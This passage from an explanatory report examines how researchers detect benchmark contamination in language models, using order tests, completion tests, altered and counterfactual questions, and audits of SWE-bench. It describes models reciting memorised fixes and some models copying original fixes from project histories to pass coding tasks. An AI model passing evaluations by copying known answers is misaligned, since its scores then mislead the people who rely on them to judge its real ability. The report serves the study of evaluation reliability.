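2. Shuffle the questions at random, calculate the probability again, and repeat this until there are 99 shuffled versions.
3. Rank all 100 versions by probability.

If the model has not seen the list, the published order is in effect just another shuffle, and it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Leaving ties aside, its chance of coming first is exactly 1 in 100. In general, if b out of m shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the result is

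p = (b + 1)/(m + 1),

and for an uncontaminated model the chance that p is at most 0.05 is itself at most 5 per cent. This holds for any model and any number of questions.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the test can still miss a leak. If the developer shuffled the questions, or the training data contained them on separate web pages, the model would show no preference for the benchmark's order. The guarantee also fails if the questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model might assign such an order a higher probability without having seen it. A positive result applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't identify which questions the model can answer from memory.

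### Asking the same question many times

Researchers who can only read a model's replies can test for memorisation by asking the same question repeatedly, because a model that recites a stored solution should produce nearly the same text each time. Dong and colleagues built a detection method on this idea in 2024. It takes one answer at temperature 0 and 50 more at temperature 0.8, and cuts each to 100 tokens. It then counts how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each of the 50 into the first. An answer within five edits counts as close. The original version flags a question if more than 1 per cent of the 50 answers are close, so one is enough.

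In March 2026, Sela reported that this method often does no better than guessing on small models with a known leak. Sela fine-tuned models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on sets of questions that included 1, 5 or 10 copies of each leaked question, then tested how well each method separated 100 leaked questions from 100 clean ones. The table shows the share of questions each method sorted correctly for the largest model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

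| What the training adjusted | Copies | Variety of answers | Average probability | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small adapter | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| A small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| A large adapter | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| A large adapter | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| The whole model | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The whole model | 5 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| The whole model | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

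Across the 27 combinations of three benchmarks and nine training settings, the output-variety method scored above 55 per cent in 7, average probability did so in 26, and Min-K% Prob did so in 25.

One leaked problem shows why. Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. The model with the small adapter had trained on ten copies of this problem in each of three passes, yet it answered 42 on one attempt and 38 on another. Training had made the question's wording more probable, but the model had not memorised the solution, so its answers varied. When Sela trained the whole model instead of only an adapter, it gave the reference solution word for word every time.

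Sela chose the thresholds that best separated questions known to be leaked from those known to be clean. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which questions leaked, so all the figures in the table are optimistic. Dong and colleagues had also reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters, and Sela warns against applying the new findings to models of that size.

The method can also raise false alarms. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes comparing a model's solutions from separate sessions, on the grounds that real reasoning will vary. That may be true of a long program, but a one-line fix often has only one natural form, so a model that works it out will also write it the same way every time.

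### Filling in what is missing

Another approach is to hide part of a question and ask the model to supply it. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with the same 513 MMLU questions they had searched for on the web. In one task they hid a wrong option, and in the other they hid the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if a model did well enough on one or both tasks. Across six models, this flagged an average of 72.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 13.8 per cent from the web search.

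The higher figure probably overstates how much the models had memorised. A reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and an option counted as recovered if half its tokens matched. The models reproduced a wrong option exactly for 14.2 per cent of questions, which is much harder to explain by guessing, although some lists of options follow an obvious pattern that makes a missing one guessable.

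Researchers can reduce guessing by hiding a long stretch of text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They cut off the end of each question in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test, and let the model continue.

One problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave the models only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could begin many different questions. Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors.

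The table shows the results of giving the models the first 60 per cent of each question. The May 2025 version of the LiveMathBench benchmark has 100 questions and came out after Qwen2.5.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the rest exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: answered correctly from 60 per cent | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| MATH-500: answered correctly from the full question | 72.2% | 1.6% |
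| LiveMathBench: reproduced the rest exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: answered correctly from 60 per cent | 2% | 1% |
| LiveMathBench: answered correctly from the full question | 7% | 0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence that Qwen had trained on the questions, since reproducing the end of a question takes no skill at mathematics. Comparing the two models' answers is less useful, because this version of Llama could answer almost none of the full questions in this set-up, so its 2.4 per cent is not evidence of what it had stored. A version of Llama further trained to follow instructions got 43.6 per cent of the full questions right and 15 per cent of the shortened ones. It kept about a third of its score when 40 per cent of each question was missing, while Qwen kept about three-quarters.

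Qwen's drop to 2 per cent on LiveMathBench also needs careful interpretation, because the model could answer only 7 per cent of those questions even when it was given the full text. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, allows a closer comparison because its style changes little from year to year. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 from 2024 exactly and none of the 30 from 2025. Given 80 per cent, it completed 17 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. The model is very unlikely to have seen the 2025 questions, so its five completions from that year show that some endings can be guessed.

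This method can miss a leak when a model has had further training. The base version of Qwen3-14B, a later model, completed 43.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions exactly. The finished version, which was trained further to answer users, completed only 7.4 per cent, although both versions solved 74 per cent of the full problems. The further training may have erased the questions' wording, or merely made the model less likely to continue a text. A low completion rate therefore doesn't show that a finished model hasn't seen the questions.

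### Random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange result that Shao and colleagues reported in 2025: Qwen's scores on standard mathematics benchmarks rose even when it was trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards, while Llama's improved little or not at all. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Normally a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0.

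When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format that Alibaba uses for chat. The model scored 72.2 per cent on plain questions but only 50.6 per cent when the same questions came in that format.

They considered two explanations for the rest. Random rewards might help Qwen recall answers it had stored, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. If the second explanation was right, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen could not have seen.

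Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate new arithmetic. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One five-step problem was

45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81².

The inner division gives 5, and 5 − 42,875 is −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by that gives about −0.000365, so the answer is 2,025 + 0.000365 + 6,561, or about 8,586.000365. Probably nobody has published this problem.

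Few answers would match such decimals exactly, so the researchers gave partial rewards. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

with a tiny number added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 8,586 would earn almost 1, and an answer of 8,585 would earn about 0.5.

The researchers trained the model on 700 problems and held out 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when wrong answers earned higher rewards than right ones.

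Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could strengthen stored answers. Such rewards should cancel out on average, but the training method is designed to keep each token's probability within 20 per cent of its previous value, and tends to pull it back if it moves further. A token with a probability of 50 per cent has limits at 40 and 60 per cent, so the method pulls it back from both sides. For a token at 85 per cent, the upper limit would be 102 per cent, which is impossible, so the method only pulls it upwards. Over many rounds, tokens that already had high probabilities become even more probable. The model's answers to MATH-500 had high probabilities from the start, while its answers to ten-step arithmetic were typically nearer 50 per cent.

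The experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't make Qwen better at mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence that stored answers caused the gain on MATH-500, because long decimal calculations are a different kind of problem from competition questions, as well as being new. Shao and colleagues had suggested that random rewards reinforce useful habits, such as reasoning in computer code, which could help with competition problems but not with arithmetic. New competition problems would therefore have been a better comparison. The mechanism would also favour any confident answer, whether the model had stored it or worked it out.

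### Fixes that models could recite

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The model receives a report of a problem and the code from before somebody fixed it. The model must then change the code to pass tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, called SWE-bench Verified. This smaller set became a standard measure for new models.

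OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The first sign of trouble was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only" in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The problem report did not specify that setting, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

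OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's number, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change the other model's instructions or write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a separate model judged how much new information about the task the reply had revealed. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

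All three models recalled details of some tasks, but the published examples differ in how much they show.

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task number. It described the problem, which was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and reproduced the changes to the code with the correct line numbers. Nothing in the prompt would have helped it to work these out.
- **GPT-5.2** received a task number and part of the description, which said that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It reproduced the two lines that the original fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. But it put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. There they would have rejected every login of that kind.
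- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task number and a short description of a change to Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers. It quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The fix had only deleted these lines, so a model could have learned them from an earlier version of Astropy without ever seeing the fix.

OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and filtering training data with canary strings. A canary string is a unique, meaningless run of characters that authors put in their benchmark files so that developers can find and remove any document containing it. This works only if developers run the filter and copies keep the string. A canary string would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the original fixes were already on GitHub in files without one.

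### Recalling a fix and needing it

A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI's questioner had 15 turns and knew the answer, whereas the benchmark gives a model only the code and a problem report and doesn't ask it to remember anything. To measure how much recall added to the score, researchers would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that hadn't seen the test, as in the experiments with planted questions.

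Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so it had not needed to copy the fix in about two-thirds of them, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks are better evidence that exposure raised the score, because passing them seemed to require information that was missing from the problem report. They make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 would have failed all of them without that information, having it added 6.2 points to the score. Recall may have helped on other tasks too. But some of the information could have come from Django's public documentation, which a good programmer might also know.

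*Cross-Context Verification* cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models could recall file locations up to 76 per cent of the time for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53 per cent for files from elsewhere. The second figure suggests that a model can get many locations right without having seen the benchmark. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' successful solutions on its own tasks with the original code changes and found them too different to be word-for-word copies. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model could remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

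Anthropic flags tasks that show signs of memorisation. A blog post, *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 without those tasks. That supports the claim that the newer model had improved, but the blogger complains that Anthropic still reported a score that included the flagged tasks and did not identify them.

OpenAI's audit also found a problem that lowers scores instead of raising them. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that the problem report never mentioned, so a solution using any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

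The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were difficult for o3. But if no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without outside information, the highest possible score from problem-solving alone would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so further gains would have depended increasingly on knowing what the tests required.

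### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 longer tasks from 11 software projects. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

In July, about five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

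Some of the faults made the tasks too hard and others made them too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that the most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. A model can pass such a test with an incomplete solution, whether or not it has seen the original.

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues published a corrected version. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve it from the new text. One task required a program to report an application as "Sample", but its instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No model had solved this task until Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ending. All five systems they tried then solved it.

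Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the corrected tasks, and the weakest system Dan and colleagues tested solved 87.2 per cent. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores ranged from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. Comparing these results with scores on the older version can't show how much models had memorised, because the tasks and tests also changed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point about comparing old and new benchmarks in general, and recommends checking for leaks and for faulty tests separately.

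Dan and colleagues blocked internet access during the test, so the models could not look up the fixes. But those fixes were public before the companies trained the models, and Dan and colleagues accept that their precautions don't rule out memorisation. Their corrections to the tasks may even make memorisation harder to spot. A model that passed the "Sample" task before the correction probably knew the original fix, but now a model can pass by following the instructions.

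## What do altered questions show?

A model may have seen a test question and still be able to work out the answer. To check for this ability, researchers can change something in the question that a stored answer depends on, keep what the method depends on, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. For example, changing the target of the 24 Game from 24 to 25 exposed the table of impossible hands. The test needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can run it on commercial models.

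### One problem, four alterations

A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and then sells 13 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 6 × 8 − 13 = 35. Suppose a model's training data includes this problem, and a researcher alters it in four ways.

1. **Reworded.** "A shop packs its rolls eight to a box and has six full boxes. After customers buy 13 rolls, how many remain?" The answer is still 35.
2. **New numbers.** The baker fills 7 boxes with 9 rolls each and sells 15. The answer is now 48.
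3. **An irrelevant sentence.** "Five of the rolls are smaller than the others." The answer is still 35, but a model that is used to problems in which every number matters may subtract 5 and give 30.
4. **A changed rule.** Every number, including the answer, is in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and counts in nines instead of tens. The "13" now means one nine and three, or twelve. That leaves 48 − 12 = 36 rolls, which is four nines, so the answer is 40.

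| Version | Right answer | A model that recalls the answer gives | A model that recalls the steps gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 35 | 35, if it recognises the problem | 35, if it recognises the problem |
| New numbers | 48 | 35 | 48 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 35 | 35, if it recognises the problem | 35, or 30 if it uses every number |
| Base 9 | 40 | 35 | 35, unless it adapts the steps |

A model that computes its answers should get all four right, as long as the alterations haven't made the problem harder. The main objection to altered-question tests is that a lower score may reflect added difficulty and doesn't necessarily mean the model was recalling answers. The base-9 version, for example, is harder for most people.

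### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks with changed rules, which they called "counterfactual" tasks. The table shows four of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
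| Work out what a Python program prints | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Draw a logical conclusion | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

GPT-4 might have failed because it didn't understand the new rules. To check, the researchers asked it an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. It got 90 per cent of these questions right, so misunderstanding explains only a little of the fall in its accuracy on addition.

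The researchers also accept that the changed tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But difficulty doesn't explain how GPT-4's scores varied between bases. It did best in base 16, which needs six extra symbols, scoring 74 per cent. It scored 60 per cent in base 8, 57 per cent in base 11 and 39 per cent in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contained many more examples of them than of bases 9 and 11.

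When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose to 88 per cent. It could evidently follow a method for adding in that base, although it often failed to do so without the examples.

GPT-4's score on four-digit sums fell only to 83 per cent in base 10, but to 15 per cent in base 9. Wu, Qiu and colleagues interpret this difference as an effect of memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training data is unlikely to have contained most of their sums. GPT-4 seems more likely to have had a better-practised method for base 10 than to have stored the answers.

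Newer models still do worse in unusual bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. All eight solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. On base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts at an average of 40 per cent of the problems, the worst result of the four combinations of base and operation.

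One model with 14 billion parameters solved 14 per cent of the six-digit multiplications in base 7 on its first attempt and 84 per cent within 32 attempts. Those products have billions of possible values, so the model could not have found them by luck. It must have had a method but carried it out unreliably. The eight models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so these results don't show how large the gap is now.

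Stronger models have also done worse when the rules were changed. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) asked models to run programs in a small version of C after changing what some of its symbols meant. Performance fell sharply, even though the models were given the formal rules.

### Planning with the names removed

In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in AI research, a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, includes both Blocksworld and a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. For example, the rule that you may pick up a block with nothing on top of it might become a rule that you may "x7q" any object that is "m2k". Conventional planning software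 ignores what names mean, so it treats the two versions as the same puzzle.

The group took the idea of disguising problems from a planning problem by Drew McDermott. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), no model of the GPT-3 era found the shortest plan for more than 8 of 600 disguised problems. The later models tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) scored at most 62.6 per cent, even on undisguised problems.

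OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better, solving 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The disguised problems had been public for two years, so the researchers also made a new set with different random names, and o1-preview solved 37.3 per cent of those. It may have done better on the older set because those problems were in its training data, but the researchers had also changed the prompt format.

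By 2026, some models had come close to solving PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from planning software, averaged about 97 per cent on four of PlanBench's problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave each model every task twice, once with ordinary names and once with random strings instead, and used a program to check the plans.

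| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The stronger models in the table generally lost a smaller share of their tasks when the names changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, because it solved fewer tasks than GPT-5 with ordinary names but lost a smaller share of them, 12 per cent (from 161 to 142). Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have solved its 231 disguised tasks by retrieving stored plans, because the tasks were new and it had to produce a valid plan for each one.

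The model might still have recognised a familiar puzzle under the disguise and recalled a strategy for it. Its written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, from their structure, and never recognised the other four. If its success had depended on recognition, disguising the tasks should have reduced its score much more on the unrecognised kinds. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others.

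Random names can also make a task harder for a model, although they make no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. A person would also find it harder to keep track of "x7q" than "pick up". Some of the remaining gap may come from this extra work. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* describes a way to check this by giving the model a translation back into the ordinary names. If the model can reason in several steps and the names are the only obstacle, most of the gap should disappear.

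### School problems from templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave 50 new sets of 100 questions that could be solved by the same steps as the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered sets. Changing names lowered scores less than changing numbers did. For some models, including GPT-4o, the overall drop was negligible. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

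A drop of a few points on 100 questions is weak evidence. A model that can answer 80 per cent of questions of a certain kind will typically score about 4 points above or below that on any particular hundred, by chance. Chance could also move 21 of 25 models in the same direction, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new ones, most models would do better on them.

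Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. They found a significant drop in only 8 models. They also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Once they accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of the 8.

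The researchers then changed the format of the prompt to look for the causes of the drop. For Phi-2, a small model, the drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably struggled with the calculations. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only two models for which the researchers could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. This doesn't prove that the other 18 never relied on recall, because a test on 100 templates can miss a small effect.

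*GSM-Symbolic* found the largest drop in scores, up to 65 per cent, when problems included an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. This is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence that the models had memorised the answers. A model that recognised a problem and recited its answer would have scored as well as before, because the answer hadn't changed. It is more likely that the models had learned that school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

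Długosz and colleagues didn't test the leading models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several GPT-5 models, among others, and changed the meaning of problems as well as their names and numbers. Across all the models, scores fell most when the two kinds of change were combined. These combinations are also the most likely to make a problem harder.

### Competition problems that need another method

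To detect a model that has memorised the steps of a solution, a researcher has to write a problem that looks like the original but needs a different method, because the memorised steps still work when only the numbers change. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one, and neither version has the same answer as the original.

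| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

Stored answers can't explain o1-mini's score on the original problems, since it did just as well when the answers changed. Its score fell 16 points on the hard versions, perhaps because it applied stored methods where they didn't work. But the students had deliberately made those versions harder, so the fall doesn't measure recall.

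The results for one older model, MetaMath-13B, are much clearer evidence of memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's training set, which developers may train models on, and the rest came from its test set. On the training-set problems, MetaMath-13B got 32 per cent of the originals right but only 7 per cent of the simple versions. On the test-set problems, it got 5 per cent of the originals and 8 per cent of the simple versions right. If the simple changes had made problems harder, its score on the test-set problems should have fallen too.

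Models from 2025 lost less on altered problems from mathematical olympiads. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested five of them on original and altered problems. Grok 4's score fell from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 71.7 to 68.2 and o3's from 63.9 to 61.1. Even if recall caused the whole drop, it accounted for less than 10 per cent of each model's original score.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) reports a sharper drop on problems from the Putnam, a difficult American competition for university students. The researchers changed the constants and variable names in 100 of 522 problems and concluded that many models still relied on memorised material. They describe the altered problems as equally difficult, but accept that having only 100 limits how precisely they can measure the drop. But new constants can change how hard a problem is. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026)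 points out that new constants alter a problem's mathematical conditions as well as testing memory, so it changes only how problems are presented.

### Was the new version harder?

Researchers can check whether an altered question is harder by giving both versions to people who haven't seen either. If their scores fall as much as the model's, the new version is probably harder. Wu, Qiu and colleagues didn't run this comparison for their counterfactual tasks. They suggest, without testing it, that people might also do worse under time pressure but could adapt if they had long enough, which is plausible for arithmetic in base 9.

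Researchers can also try to match the difficulty in advance by keeping the number of steps and the size of the numbers the same. Alternatively, they can subtract the drop in score of a model that has not seen the originals, as Xiao and Cheng did. MetaMath's results allow a similar comparison, because researchers can use the problems from the test set to measure how much harder the simple changes made the questions for that model.

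A model may also get an altered version of a familiar puzzle wrong because it treats the odd condition as a typing error and answers the usual version. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this explanation with school-level problems by telling the models that each problem was correct as written. Scores on the altered problems were still more than 45 per cent lower on average than on the originals, so attempts to correct supposed errors explain little of the drop.

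A model's answers to contradictory questions are harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious what a good solver should do with a premise that contradicts the problem. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after changes that should leave the answer the same. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that one kind of change, adding a contradictory premise, decided most of the outcomes.

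The same work compared four open models and found 20 pairs of results in which two models had attempted the same problem. The two models agreed in every pair. This suggests that the outcome depended more on the problem and its alteration than on what each model had stored. But the models may have trained on much of the same text, so shared memories could also produce this pattern.

### Which wrong answer did the model give?

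The wrong answers can be more informative than the size of the drop in score. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 original questions right and 70 of the altered versions. One makes scattered arithmetic errors. The other gives the original question's answer in 20 of its 30 mistakes. Greater difficulty could explain the first model's errors, but it wouldn't usually make a model repeat the original answers, so that repetition is the most specific sign of recall that an altered question can produce.

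A good test leaves out altered questions that have the same answer as the original, because a model that ignored the change would still get them right. For example, 23 + 45 makes 68 in both base 9 and base 10, because neither column needs a carry. About a quarter of all sums of two-digit numbers in base 9 come out the same in both bases.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model some examples of the new rules, and counts how often it still gives the answer from ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted as it saw more examples, but it still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. Weaker models did so even more often. A model could produce these answers by retrieving stored sums or by computing with the usual rules, so they show only that it fell back on something familiar.

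*MATH-Perturb* contains a similar case. Three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the chance that they are in three consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit between the first and the third. When the three sit together, this happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

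Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on this problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of those failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It may have recalled the original solution, but a careless solver who had never seen the original problem could make the same mistake.

After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that, on hard versions of problems the model could otherwise solve, memorisation caused about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, and they depend on how the researchers judged mistakes like this one. Researchers could get a better estimate by also measuring, for comparison, how often the model takes the same shortcut on a problem whose original it has never seen.

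*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) calls for companion problems that read like the original but give a wrong answer to anyone who copies its reasoning. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deletes the question and leaves only the facts of the problem. Some models still gave the original answer, with exactly the same reasoning. A reader can often guess the missing question in a school problem, so a correct answer alone would prove little. The identical reasoning is stronger evidence that the model had stored a solution.

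### What a steady score leaves open

If a model does equally well on questions that have been altered so that their answers change, it can't be relying only on stored answers to the originals, though it may still lack a general method.

A model that answers an altered question correctly may have stored a recipe that still works after the alteration. A model that always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will solve the baker's problem with any numbers, but it will fail if the baker eats two rolls from each box before selling any. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would also still work after many changes to the numbers.

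A model may also undo the alteration. Wu, Qiu and colleagues describe replacing every "dogs" with "headphones" in a logic problem. A model that had memorised the original could swap the word back and give the stored conclusion. Undoing the change would be harder in base 9 arithmetic, because the new rule changes the calculation itself.

Finally, the altered version may be in the training data. Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022 and the *GSM-Symbolic* templates since 2024, so the training data of newer models may include both. *GSM-Symbolic* can produce new numbers, but a developer could train a model on thousands of examples from the same 100 templates. A high score would then show only that the model could fill in those templates. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new tasks, although all eight kinds of task came from a 2023 competition.

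## What do new and private questions show?

Every altered question starts from one that the model may have seen. Researchers can avoid this by asking questions that aren't in the model's training data. They can use questions written after the training cut-off, since a model whose data end in September 2021 can't have stored the answer to a contest problem from 2022. They can also write their own questions and keep them private, or write a new set that matches a public benchmark in style and difficulty and compare a model's scores on the two.

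### GPT-4 before and after September 2021

Codeforces has held programming contests since 2010 and keeps the problems online afterwards. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, collected 4,957 of these problems and submitted GPT-4's programs to the site's judge. OpenAI had said the model's training cut-off was September 2021.

| Difficulty | One attempt, older problems | One attempt, newer problems | Five attempts, older problems | Five attempts, newer problems |
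|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 12% | 94% | 20% |
| Medium | 44% | 0% | 69% | 3% |
| Hard | 11% | 0% | 21% | 1% |

The columns for five attempts count a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed.

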